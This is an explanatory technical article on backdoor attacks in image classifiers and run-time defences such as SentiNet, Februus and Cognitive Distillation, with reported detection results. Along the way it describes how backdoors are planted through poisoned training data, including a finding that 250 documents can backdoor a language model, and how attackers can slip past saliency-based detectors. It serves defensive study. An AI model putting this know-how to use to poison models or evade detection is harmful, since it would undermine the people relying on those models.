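# Detecting backdoor triggers in deployed models with saliency maps and blended inputs

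## Backdoors, triggers and checking inputs at run time

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted, usually by tampering with the training data, and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a phrase in a prompt or a slight distortion of a whole photograph. The model works as its user expects on inputs without the trigger (clean inputs), but on triggered inputs it gives the output the attacker chose. In a classifier, this output is called the target class.

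Researchers published the first backdoor attacks on neural networks in 2017 and have proposed defences ever since. One family of defences tests inputs while the model is in use and flags any that seem to carry a trigger. Some of these tests estimate which part of the input drives the prediction. Others alter the input, for instance by overlaying a second image, and check whether the prediction changes.

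### How a backdoor gets into a model

In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) built a backdoor into a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They took 600 training images, a little over 1% of the total, drew a nine-pixel square in the bottom right corner of each, and changed their labels to 7. Then they trained the network on these images together with the untouched ones. The network classified 98.86% of clean test digits correctly, but when they added the square to the digits, it classified 99.86% of them as 7.

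A network learns a backdoor through ordinary training, which adjusts its weights until its outputs match the labels. If training images with a square in the corner are labelled 7, the network learns that pattern as it would any other, and easily, because the square always looks the same. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) examined networks that they had backdoored in a similar way and found filters in the first layer that seemed to recognise only the trigger.

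Testing accuracy on clean images does not reveal the backdoor. An honestly trained network scored 98.62% on the same clean digits, slightly worse than the backdoored one. Gu and his co-authors trained 90 backdoored digit classifiers, one for every pair of a true digit and a false label, and their error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network. The validation images that a user holds back for testing are clean, so they measure only the behaviour that the attacker preserved, and adding more clean images would not help. Gu and his co-authors also built a traffic-sign detector that classified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a yellow square stuck on them. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the honest version, and it misclassified 90.3% of the stop signs with the trigger. They then put a Post-it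 note on a real stop sign near their office, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The attacker needs little poisoned data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added 57 doctored photographs to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000. The trained model then identified people wearing a particular pair of purple sunglasses as the attacker's chosen person more than 90% of the time. For language models, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The same number worked for every model size they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training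 text.

### What the defender has to work with

The typical victim either had a contractor train the model or downloaded it from a public repository and perhaps adapted it. Adapting the model does not reliably remove the backdoor. When Gu and his co-authors retrained the last layers of their backdoored American sign classifier on clean Swedish signs, the new classifier scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, a drop that a network without the backdoor did not show.

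Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, describe a defender who can act only once the model is finished, but who can inspect its inputs and outputs and run it on some inputs known to be clean. If the defender uses these clean inputs to decide how suspicious an input must be before it is flagged, they are called the calibration set. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defence, call access to clean held-out data a standard assumption of the field. The defender has no examples of triggered inputs and does not know the trigger's shape, size or position. Some tests also require the model's weights, while others need only its outputs.

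One option is to check the model before using it. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign any image to a given class. It repeats the search for every class and treats the model as backdoored if one class needs an unusually small pattern. This kind of check can take as long as needed and has to succeed only once. But it must reconstruct the trigger without an example of it, and it will miss types of trigger that its search does not cover.

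Checking inputs at run time avoids the need to reconstruct the trigger, because during an attack the trigger is already in the input and the defender only has to detect it. However, the defender must test every input within the time the application allows, and any clean input can cause a false alarm. Detecting an attack also does not remove the backdoor from the model.

### Kinds of trigger

How well a run-time test works depends heavily on the trigger. Many image triggers fit one formula, which Chen and colleagues use in slightly different notation:

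x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t

Here x is the clean image, t is the trigger pattern, and m is a mask that gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. If m is 1 inside a small region and 0 everywhere else, the trigger is a patch, such as the square on the digit or the note on the stop sign. If m has the same low value at every pixel, the trigger is a full-image blend, with the pattern faintly visible across the whole picture. Chen and colleagues tried this with a Hello Kitty cartoon and with random noise. An attacker can keep the blend very faint in the training data, where someone might look, and make it stronger during the attack so that it works more often.

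A warping trigger moves an image's existing pixels instead of adding anything to it. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) drew random displacements for a 4-by-4 grid of points, interpolated them smoothly across the image, and applied the same slight warp to every image meant to trigger the backdoor. People asked to tell clean from triggered images were wrong 28% of the time, compared with at most 7.7% for four older kinds of trigger. At first the networks learned pixel artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself, which made them easier to expose. Nguyen and Tran fixed this by adding training images with other, random warps and correct labels.

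A trigger can also be source-specific, meaning that it works only on images from certain classes, even if the pattern is an ordinary patch. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) made such a trigger by adding cover images to the training data. These are pictures from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, so the network has to learn to respond to the trigger only when it appears with features of the source class. In a traffic-sign experiment, cover images making up just 0.1% of the training data were enough. The network classified 97% of triggered images from the source class as the target class, but only 12.1% of triggered images from other classes.

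A sample-specific trigger has a different pattern in each image. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, used an encoder network to hide a short string of text in an image as faint noise. The noise varies with the image, but the string stays the same, and the classifier learns to associate it with the target class.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map gives each part of an input a score that estimates how much that part contributed to the prediction. For an image, the scores are usually drawn as a heat map; for text, each word gets a score.

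The oldest method of computing saliency maps for deep image classifiers uses gradients. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, begin with a linear model, where the score of a class is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. The saliency of a pixel is the absolute value of its derivative (for a colour image, the largest absolute value over the three channels). Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network.

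Such pixel maps tend to be noisy, and many of the tests use a coarser method called Grad-CAM. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, each of which records where in the image a learned feature occurs. It computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map, averages that gradient into one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values. This produces a blurry heat map of the regions that raise the class score.

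Another approach is to remove parts of the input and see how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the network's best guess became "tennis ball". For text, one can delete or mask one word at a time. The method needs a separate run of the model for every position. It needs no access to the model's structure, weights or gradients, as *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) points out, so it also works for a model available only through a web interface.

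Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are a third source of saliency maps. At each layer, a transformer computes the new representation of a word or image patch as a weighted average over the others. It computes these attention weights as part of its normal operation, so a defender who can read them gets a map with almost no extra computation.

The methods can disagree because they measure different things. A gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change to the input, while removing part of the input shows the effect of a large one. An attention weight measures how much one part of the input fed into another at some stage, which may not have affected the answer.

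### Blended inputs and trigger dominance

A blended input is the input under test mixed with another one. For images, the defender takes a weighted average, pixel by pixel, of the input and an ordinary clean image. (A blend trigger uses the same arithmetic, but the attacker does the mixing, with a secret pattern.) Gao and colleagues blended a clean 8 in turn with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the network's predictions varied. When they repeated this with the square in the corner of the 8, the network predicted 7 every time.

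This result depends on the assumption, called trigger dominance, that a trigger decides the prediction whatever else the input contains. Tang and colleagues tested this by pasting a trigger onto random images that belonged to no class of the traffic-sign classifier, and at least 98.7% of these were classified as the target class. On real traffic signs, dominance depended on how many classes the poisoned training images came from. The trigger sent only 54.6% of signs across all classes to the target class when the poisoned images came from a single class, and 95.8% when they came from ten. Features of a genuine sign can evidently weaken the trigger's effect unless the network has learned from its training data to ignore them.

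Where a trigger does dominate the prediction, both kinds of test should reveal it. If nine pixels determine the prediction, a saliency map should concentrate on those pixels, and pasting the same region onto another image should produce the same prediction. SentiNet, an early run-time test, relies on this. If the rest of the image hardly matters, blending in other images should hardly change the prediction. Gao and colleagues based their test, STRIP, on this idea.

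Both tests need more than a trigger that dominates the model's prediction, though. A saliency map helps only if the trigger occupies a compact region, and a warp or a full-image blend covers the whole image. Blending helps only if the trigger still works after the defender has diluted it. A source-specific trigger undermines both tests because it needs the features of its source class, which blending obscures and which are left behind when the defender cuts out the trigger. Li and colleagues argue that sample-specific triggers also defeat both tests. This is clear for saliency tests that look for the same region across many images. It is less clear for blending, because every blended copy contains the same original input and therefore the same trigger, so the result depends on whether the hidden string survives the overlay.

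### Counting errors

Suppose a defender runs a test on 1,000 clean and 100 triggered inputs, with these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 20 | 980 |
| Triggered inputs | 90 | 10 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that the test flags, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The detection rate is the share of triggered inputs that it flags, here 90%, and the miss rate is the remaining 10%. These figures can make the test look more useful than it would be in practice, because attacks are presumably rare. If one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, the test raises about 200 false alarms for every 10,000 inputs, and at most one correct alarm.

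Most of the tests produce a suspicion score, and the defender chooses the threshold, commonly so that a small share of the calibration set, say 1%, would cause an alarm. The miss rate then follows from the chosen false-alarm rate. That false-alarm rate is only an estimate. With 100 calibration inputs, a 1% threshold depends on a single image.

Researchers often compare tests without fixing a threshold by reporting the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a random triggered input gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. If three clean inputs score 1, 3 and 6, and two triggered inputs score 5 and 9, the triggered input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUROC averages over all thresholds, a test can have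 a high AUROC and still miss many attacks at the low false-alarm rates acceptable in a working system.

Abad and colleagues complain that metrics in this literature have inconsistent names, and the abbreviation FAR is easy to misread. In the STRIP paper, Gao and colleagues borrow their terms from access control. Their "false rejection rate" (FRR) is the false-alarm rate, and their "false acceptance rate" (FAR) is the miss rate. Many later papers on backdoors use the same terms, but elsewhere FAR often stands for "false alarm rate", the opposite kind of error. So a FAR of 1% in a paper that follows STRIP means that the test misses 1% of triggered inputs, not that it stops 1% of clean ones.

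## SentiNet: pasting the most influential region onto other images

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018; revised 2020) presents a run-time test that assumes a backdoor trigger dominates the model's prediction. The test finds the most salient region of an image, pastes it onto clean images and counts how many of them the model then assigns to the same class as the original image. A 2025 survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, still uses SentiNet as its example of detecting backdoors with saliency maps.

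The defender needs a set of clean images and the model's weights, because the saliency map uses gradients. According to Guo and colleagues, the method also assumes that the trigger is small, works on images of any class, and has edges clear enough for a segmentation program to cut it out. Chou and his co-authors wanted to catch any pattern that occupies one small area and fools the model on many different images. Besides backdoor triggers, this includes adversarial patches, which are printed patterns optimised to fool a model that nobody has tampered with.

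### Finding the region

SentiNet first looks for other classes that the image might belong to. A program called selective search divides the image into regions along its edges and patterns, and the model classifies each region separately. SentiNet keeps the few classes with the highest confidence, excluding the model's prediction for the whole image. For a stop sign with a trigger sticker, that prediction might be "speed limit", but the model should classify a region without the sticker as "stop". Chou and his co-authors suggest keeping slightly more classes than a typical image contains. They use two for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with about 1.5 classes per image.

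The next step is to compute a Grad-CAM heat map for the original prediction. Let y be the model's score for that class, before the model converts its scores into probabilities. Let Aₖ be the k-th feature map of a late layer, with the value Aₖ(i, j) at row i and column j, and let Z be the number of positions in the map. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The heat map H is then:

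H(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j))

The weight αₖ estimates how much the class score would rise if feature k became slightly stronger at a typical position. H is therefore large wherever features that favour the class are strong. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) discards the negative values because those positions probably belong to other classes. Maps that kept the negative values sometimes highlighted more than the object.

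The heat map has the same resolution as the feature maps, which is much lower than the image's. For VGG, a widely used image classifier, Selvaraju and his co-authors obtained a 14-by-14 grid. Each cell covers a 16-by-16-pixel block of a 224-pixel-wide image, and a small trigger may fill only part of a block.

SentiNet turns the heat map into a mask by keeping every position with at least 15% of the maximum value. If the maximum is 8, the mask includes every position with a value of at least 1.2. Selvaraju and colleagues had used the same threshold to draw boxes around whole objects such as cats and dogs. The threshold is low for a trigger, so the mask often includes some of the surrounding image.

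To trim the mask, SentiNet computes a Grad-CAM mask for each of the other classes and subtracts it from the original mask. On the stop sign, the mask for "speed limit" might cover the sticker and some of the lettering, while the mask for "stop" covers the lettering but not the sticker. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the sticker. The 2020 workshop version of *SentiNet* also keeps the untrimmed mask as a candidate, which helps if the subtraction removes part of the trigger.

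### Testing the region

SentiNet pastes each candidate region onto 100 clean images and runs the model on the results. Its first score is the number of these images that the model assigns to the class it predicted for the input under test. This number should be close to 100 for a trigger but low for a harmless detail, such as a dog's ear, because the rest of each clean image still contains plenty of evidence for its true class.

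This count alone would cause false alarms whenever the region is large. If a dog fills most of a photograph, the salient region may be most of the dog. Pasting that region onto a picture of a car hides the car, so the model correctly predicts "dog". The count would be high even though the photograph contains no trigger.

As a control, SentiNet therefore also pastes patches with the same shape and position but filled with a meaningless pattern, such as random noise. The second score is the model's average confidence in its predictions on these images. Since noise has no features of any particular class, this score mainly reflects how much of each clean image the patch covers. If confidence stays high, the patch has left enough of the image visible, and a high count in the first test must be due to what was in the region. If confidence falls sharply, covering the image may be enough to explain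 the high count.

Here is how three regions might score on a road-sign classifier, with invented numbers:

| Region | Clean images converted | Average confidence with noise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trigger sticker | 96 of 100 | 0.94 | Alarm |
| One letter from a clean stop sign | 7 of 100 | 0.94 | No alarm |
| Almost all of a clean stop sign | 89 of 100 | 0.35 | No alarm |

The sticker and the large piece of stop sign have similar counts, so only the noise score separates them. The sticker and the letter have the same noise score because they are the same size, but their counts differ greatly.

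SentiNet computes both scores for a set of clean images and fits a boundary around the resulting points. An input whose scores fall outside the boundary counts as an attack. Chou and his co-authors considered setting a threshold for each score, but found it hard to say where the thresholds should lie or which score should matter more. Clean regions that convert many images usually also cover much of them, which lowers the noise score, so the boundary allows a high count only when the noise score is low.

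Fitting the boundary requires no triggered images, but the boundary describes only the clean images used to fit it. If the images the deployed model receives have larger or more distinctive objects than those clean images, more of them will fall outside the boundary.

### Detection and false alarms

Chou and his co-authors tested SentiNet on two backdoored models. In face recognition, the trigger worked on 368 photographs, and SentiNet caught 365 of them (99.2%) while flagging 0.3% of the clean photographs. On road signs, it caught only 114 of 134 triggered images (85.1%) and flagged 19 of 145 clean ones (13.1%). With so few clean signs, the false-alarm rate is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 20%), but even at 9%, a car using this test would reject about one clean sign in eleven.

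Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result on road signs to coarse heat maps. If the mask around a trigger is too wide, the pasted region covers more of the clean image and the noise score drops, so the trigger resembles a large harmless region. If masks are too wide on only some clean signs, the clean points presumably also scatter, which makes it hard to draw a tight boundary around them.

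SentiNet's average results look better, with 96.22% of attacks detected and 95.36% of clean inputs passed across all the attacks in the long version of the paper. But these averages include adversarial patches, which were tested on unmodified models. The patch tests had a false alarm rate of 4.8%, or 9.8% on video of a printed patch. The original paper's evidence on backdoors comes only from the faces and the road signs.

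*Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023) tested SentiNet independently on a different kind of backdoor. A visual prompt is a learned pattern of pixels that, when added to the input, adapts an existing model to a new task without changing its weights. In this attack the backdoor is in the prompt. The experiment used 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images, with these results on four models:

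| Model | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 9.2% |
| BiT-M | 8.3% | 8.5% |
| Instagram | 1.0% | 11.3% |
| CLIP | 35.2% | 9.1% |

The false-alarm rates are close to the one for road signs and far above the one for faces, which suggests that the face result was unusually good. CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, accounts for most of the misses. In every miss, Grad-CAM had failed to locate the trigger accurately, and pasting cannot reveal a trigger outside the pasted region. Later tests of saliency maps on planted backdoors also exposed this weakness in locating triggers.

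SentiNet is also slow. Every candidate region requires 200 runs of the model, 100 with the region and 100 with noise, on top of the runs for the segments and the heat maps. Chou and his co-authors report about 2.5 seconds per image. Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), in *Februus*, measured 23.3 seconds for SentiNet on their own task. Either delay could be tolerable for an identity check, but both far exceed the 100 milliseconds that Doan and his co-authors cite as acceptable for a self-driving car.

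### Large triggers and unreliable triggers

The noise control that keeps SentiNet from flagging large harmless regions can also let large triggers escape detection. If a trigger covers half the image, a noise patch of the same size hides half of every clean image and lowers the model's confidence. SentiNet then cannot tell whether the trigger changed the model's predictions through its pattern or by covering the original content. Chou and his co-authors acknowledge this weakness. An attacker who exploits it has to use a conspicuous trigger, which is a serious drawback if people look at the images, but much less of one if a camera sends them straight to a model.

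An attacker can also choose a trigger that works less often. *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* tried a 4-by-4-pixel trigger on ResNet-50 that succeeded on 61.56% of images, and SentiNet's miss rate rose from zero to 37.1%. A trigger that often fails on its intended images will also fail on many of the clean images that SentiNet pastes it onto, so the number of images it fools drops towards that of a harmless region. An attacker who can try repeatedly, for instance by submitting one photograph after another to a website, may accept failing on almost 40% of attempts.

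### Februus: repainting the region instead of raising an alarm

A self-driving car that correctly detects a trigger on a sign still has to know what the sign says. Doan and his co-authors therefore designed Februus to remove the trigger. It computes the same Grad-CAM heat map as SentiNet, covers the hottest region with a plain box, and uses another network to repaint the covered area. The model then classifies the repainted image.

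Repainting matters because simply cutting out the region reduced accuracy by as much as 10%. Februus repaints with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. Februus uses two discriminators, one that checks the whole image for consistency and one that checks only the repainted part. The GAN trains on unlabelled images with grey boxes of random sizes in random places, so the defender does not need to know what the trigger looks like. The generator learns to fill the gap with what usually belongs there, such as more of a red sign or a cheek, and this is unlikely to include a secret trigger.

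The defender decides once for each task how much to remove. Doan and his co-authors removed as much as they could while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out images below 2%. They tested four models, with triggers that included a flower, a Post-it note and a facial tattoo. Februus reduced the success rate of every attack from 100% to at most 0.25%.

Februus has no false-alarm rate because it repaints part of every image, whether or not it contains a trigger. The corresponding drawback is lower accuracy on clean images, which fell slightly in these tests, from 90.79% to 90.18% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and from 96.78% to 95.13% on German traffic signs. The whole process took 6 to 30 milliseconds per image, since it needs one heat map and one repainting instead of hundreds of runs.

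Large triggers cause a different problem for Februus than for SentiNet. When a Post-it note covered a quarter of a traffic sign, Februus still reduced the attack's success rate to 1.93%, but the model classified only 80.61% of the repainted signs correctly because too much of the sign had been removed with the trigger.

Februus does not depend on the trigger working on other images, so it should help against source-specific triggers. Doan et al. designed a trigger to work only on photographs of 50 of the 170 people in a face-recognition dataset. Februus reduced the trigger's success rate on those people from 97.95% to 15.24%. Removing larger regions would have lowered the rate further but also reduced accuracy.

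Other researchers obtained much worse results. *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (2022) tested Februus on four datasets. Februus reduced the success rate of patch-trigger attacks to 12.63% on CIFAR-10 and 21.02% on German traffic signs, but only to 96.24% on handwritten digits. It predictably did little against triggers that cover the whole image. The success rate never fell below 92% for blends made with a second picture and stayed between 70% and 99% for warps.

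More surprisingly, accuracy on clean images also fell sharply. On the models with patch triggers, it dropped by 49.17 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 35.30 on traffic signs, where Doan and his co-authors had reported losses of 0.61 and 1.65. The 2022 paper explains that the hottest region of a clean image is usually the object, so Februus removes what the model needs to classify it. The comparison is not quite fair, because this version filled the gaps with a simple routine from OpenCV, an image-processing library, instead of a GAN. The routine extends the surrounding colours into the gap and cannot restore a missing object. But the result shows how much Februus depends on its GAN, which has to be trained on images similar to those in use.

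In *Mask and Restore*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested Februus with newer kinds of heat map in place of Grad-CAM and found that it successfully cleaned images with visible patch triggers. They objected that Februus needs access to the inside of the model, which companies that sell predictions over the internet do not provide. Their own method, which needs no heat map, hides three quarters of the image at random, fills in the hidden parts with a pretrained network, and gets a new label from the model. After many repetitions, it treats parts of the image as suspicious if removing them tends to change the label or if they look very different once restored. It then removes and restores the most suspicious parts, much as Februus does.

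### Hiding a trigger from the heat map

SentiNet and Februus both fail if the heat map highlights the wrong region, so an attacker who knows about them would try to manipulate Grad-CAM's output. The workshop version of *SentiNet* examines this with adversarial patches on an unmodified VGG network. Because Grad-CAM consists of differentiable operations, an attacker who controls every pixel in the image can adjust them step by step until the heat map has a desired shape. But someone who puts a sticker on a sign controls only the sticker. When Chou and his co-authors changed only one corner of the image and tried to make the heat map highlight the opposite corner, the highlighted region stayed close to the altered pixels.

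SentiNet also tests patches designed to fool the model without attracting the heat map. The less salient a patch became, the less often it fooled the model. One would hope for this tradeoff, since Grad-CAM highlights the features that raise the predicted class's score, and a patch has to produce such features to change the prediction. Patches that could evade SentiNet failed to fool the model on most images.

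However, the attacker in these experiments could change only the patch. Someone who plants a backdoor may also control the model's training, and can teach the model to respond to the trigger without Grad-CAM highlighting it. Doan and colleagues tried this on Belgian traffic signs by penalizing the model during training whenever its heat map responded to a triggered image. A weak penalty had little or no effect on Februus. A strong one reduced both the model's accuracy and the trigger's success rate, and the model's average confidence fell below 20%, which a defender would notice. This looks like the same conflict as with patches, though this penalty may just have been a poor way to hide a trigger. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) describes backdoored models whose heat maps hardly overlap with the trigger, so the conflict need not arise when the attacker trains the model.

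## Do saliency maps find the trigger? Tests on planted backdoors

SentiNet and Februus only work if the saliency map covers the trigger. Saliency maps are usually hard to check because nobody knows which pixels the network used. A planted backdoor is an exception, because the experimenters chose the trigger, know where it is, and know that the network would have classified the image differently without it.

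Other ways of grading saliency maps are less reliable. A common one is to delete the pixels the map scores highest and see how far the class score falls. But an image with holes looks unlike the training data, so the score may fall for that reason alone. Retraining the network on such images solves this problem, but the retrained network is no longer the one the map was meant to explain. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) makes both objections and proposes planted triggers instead. Replacing a trigger's pixels with the original ones leaves an ordinary photograph.

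### Seven methods on 36 backdoored networks

In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) planted backdoors in 36 ImageNet classifiers, all versions of VGG-16, ResNet-50 or AlexNet, and tested how well seven saliency methods located the triggers. Half the classifiers had one target class and a grey square trigger 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, placed in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other half had eight target classes each, with 20-pixel triggers that differed in colour, texture or shape.

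Three of the methods were plain gradients, Grad-CAM and occlusion with a sliding square. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients during the backward pass, which gives a cleaner map, and guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by the Grad-CAM map. Feature ablation blanks out fixed groups of pixels. LIME runs the network on many copies of the image with different parts hidden, fits a linear model to the resulting probabilities, and uses that model's weights as saliency scores.

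Lin and colleagues drew the smallest box that enclosed everything the map highlighted and graded it in two main ways. One grade was the overlap with the true trigger, meaning the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. This is a strict measure. A box of exactly the right size that is off by half the trigger's width scores only 0.33. For the other grade, they replaced everything inside the box with the original pixels and checked whether the network now gave the correct label. These are the shares of images with the correct label restored, for grey squares at random positions:

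| Network | Side of square | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Occlusion | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 20 pixels | 92% | 51% | 68% | 93% |
| VGG-16 | 60 pixels | 84% | 22% | 9% | 68% |
| ResNet-50 | 20 pixels | 45% | 97% | 92% | 98% |
| ResNet-50 | 60 pixels | 71% | 47% | 15% | 69% |
| AlexNet | 20 pixels | 88% | 44% | 78% | 91% |
| AlexNet | 60 pixels | 98% | 40% | 55% | 64% |

Grad-CAM, the method behind SentiNet and Februus, did well only on ResNet-50, where its boxes usually contained the whole trigger but also a lot of background. Its overlap score there for the 20-pixel squares was 0.17, which is what a box about six times the size of the trigger would get. On VGG-16 and AlexNet, it tended to highlight only a small part of the trigger. Either error can defeat SentiNet, since an oversized region hides too much of the clean images it is pasted onto, and a fragment of a trigger may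 not change their labels. This is consistent with *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*, which traced SentiNet's poor results on backdoored visual prompts to badly placed heat maps.

LIME performed best overall, restoring the most labels on 8 of the 18 single-target classifiers and 14 of the 18 multi-target ones. The paper's abstract overstates this result by crediting LIME with finding "the entire trigger region". On the single-target classifiers, its average overlap was about 0.43, and with 60-pixel squares it restored only 60% to 81% of labels. LIME, occlusion and feature ablation also need many runs of the network for each image, and feature ablation took more than 75 seconds per image on VGG-16.

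Even a good box may not be enough to clean an image. In one AlexNet example, the box covered nearly all of a small trigger, but the few pixels it missed still caused the wrong prediction. Lin and colleagues concluded that it is difficult to remove triggers using saliency maps, as Februus does.

Some features of this study make the methods look worse than they are. One stray speck in a far corner of the map stretches the box across the image, even if the trigger is by far the brightest spot. Yang and colleagues also object that the trigger may not be the only thing that changed the prediction. If something else in the photograph also favours the target class, a map that correctly highlights it scores lower. However, every trigger was an opaque patch, which should be the easiest kind to find. The study also graded maps only for triggered images, so it did not measure how often a map of a clean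 image would look suspicious.

### Maps that highlight harmless marks

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, came closer to measuring false alarms. They studied spurious signals, features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. In one experiment, they added a hospital's tag to every X-ray of a child's hand in the "pre-puberty" class, so that the network could learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones. Such a tag works like a backdoor trigger, but without malicious intent. They also used a striped pattern and a blurred background, and repeated the experiments with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

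For comparison, they trained normal models that ignored these signals. A model counted as relying on a signal if adding it moved more than 85% of images from other classes into the associated class, and as normal if no signal moved more than 10%. They gave both kinds of model the same tagged images and compared the saliency maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Their similarity measure gives 1 for identical images and less than 0.005 for two unrelated photographs. They counted 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high.

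| Task | Method | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hand X-rays | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knee X-rays | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dog breeds | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model used it. In the dog photographs, the plain gradient map matched the tag slightly better for the model that did not use it. Two other gradient methods gave similar results. This is probably because the tag has sharp, high-contrast edges, and gradients often respond to edges whatever the network has learned. Guided backpropagation was the best method at finding the tag when the model used it, but it also tended to highlight the tag most when the model did not.

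These figures measure similarity between pictures, so they can't be converted into a false-alarm rate, but they suggest that a bright spot on a heat map is weak evidence of a trigger. SentiNet has some protection against false alarms because it also pastes the suspect region onto other images and checks whether their labels change. A tag that the network ignores won't change them. A test that used only the heat map would lack this check.

 

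Similarity scores may not reflect how useful the maps are to practitioners, especially those who do not know what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. With no explanation, the median rating for models that relied on a spurious signal was 4. With saliency maps it was 3, whether or not participants knew there might be such a signal. So the maps made people less confident but did not lead them to reject the models. The median fell to 2 only when participants knew about the possible signals and used a different tool, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a 2022 reply, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown signals.

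A run-time test is in a somewhat better position than these participants because it receives the triggered input itself and can compare it with clean inputs. But the main difficulty is still that the trigger's appearance is unknown.

### Faint, spread-out and warped triggers

None of the four gradient methods that Adebayo and colleagues tried reliably showed that a model depended on the blurred background, even though the experimenters knew exactly where the blur was. Triggers that cover the whole image are similarly hard to find with saliency maps.

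Suppose a trigger raises the target class's score by 10 in a 224-by-224-pixel image. If the trigger is a 20-pixel square and its 400 pixels share the effect equally, each contributes 0.025. If the trigger is a faint blend over all 50,176 pixels, each contributes about 0.0002, or 125 times less. No pixel in the blend stands out, and each also carries part of the real picture, which also affects the gradient.

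Grad-CAM also has trouble with such triggers because its heat map is nearly flat if the features that respond to the trigger are about equally strong everywhere. SentiNet's mask would then cover almost the whole image, and the test would treat the trigger as a large harmless object.

A warp adds no pixels that a saliency map could highlight. The network detects it from how neighbouring pixels relate, for example from slightly bent outlines. A map may well highlight those outlines, but it would probably highlight them in the clean image too, because they belong to the object.

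### Cognitive Distillation: how much of the image the network needs

*Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) presents Cognitive Distillation, a detection method that does not depend on where the trigger is. It searches for the smallest part of an image that still produces the same model output, and flags the image if that part is unusually small.

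The search adjusts a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. A value of 1 keeps the pixel, and a value of 0 replaces it with a random colour δ:

z = m · x + (1 − m) · δ

Here x is the image under test and z is the masked version. The method looks for the mask that minimises

‖f(x) − f(z)‖₁ + α · ‖m‖₁ + β · TV(m)

where f gives the network's raw class scores and ‖ ‖₁ means the sum of absolute values. The difference between f(x) and f(z) is small if the masked image produces the same scores as the original. ‖m‖₁ is the sum of all the mask values, so it penalises every pixel that the mask keeps. TV(m), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values and so favours smooth shapes over scattered dots. The constants α and β set how much the size and smoothness of the mask count.

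The search uses a new random colour at every step. When Huang and colleagues replaced removed pixels with black instead, the mask missed the dark parts of a black-and-white trigger, because removing a black pixel changed nothing.

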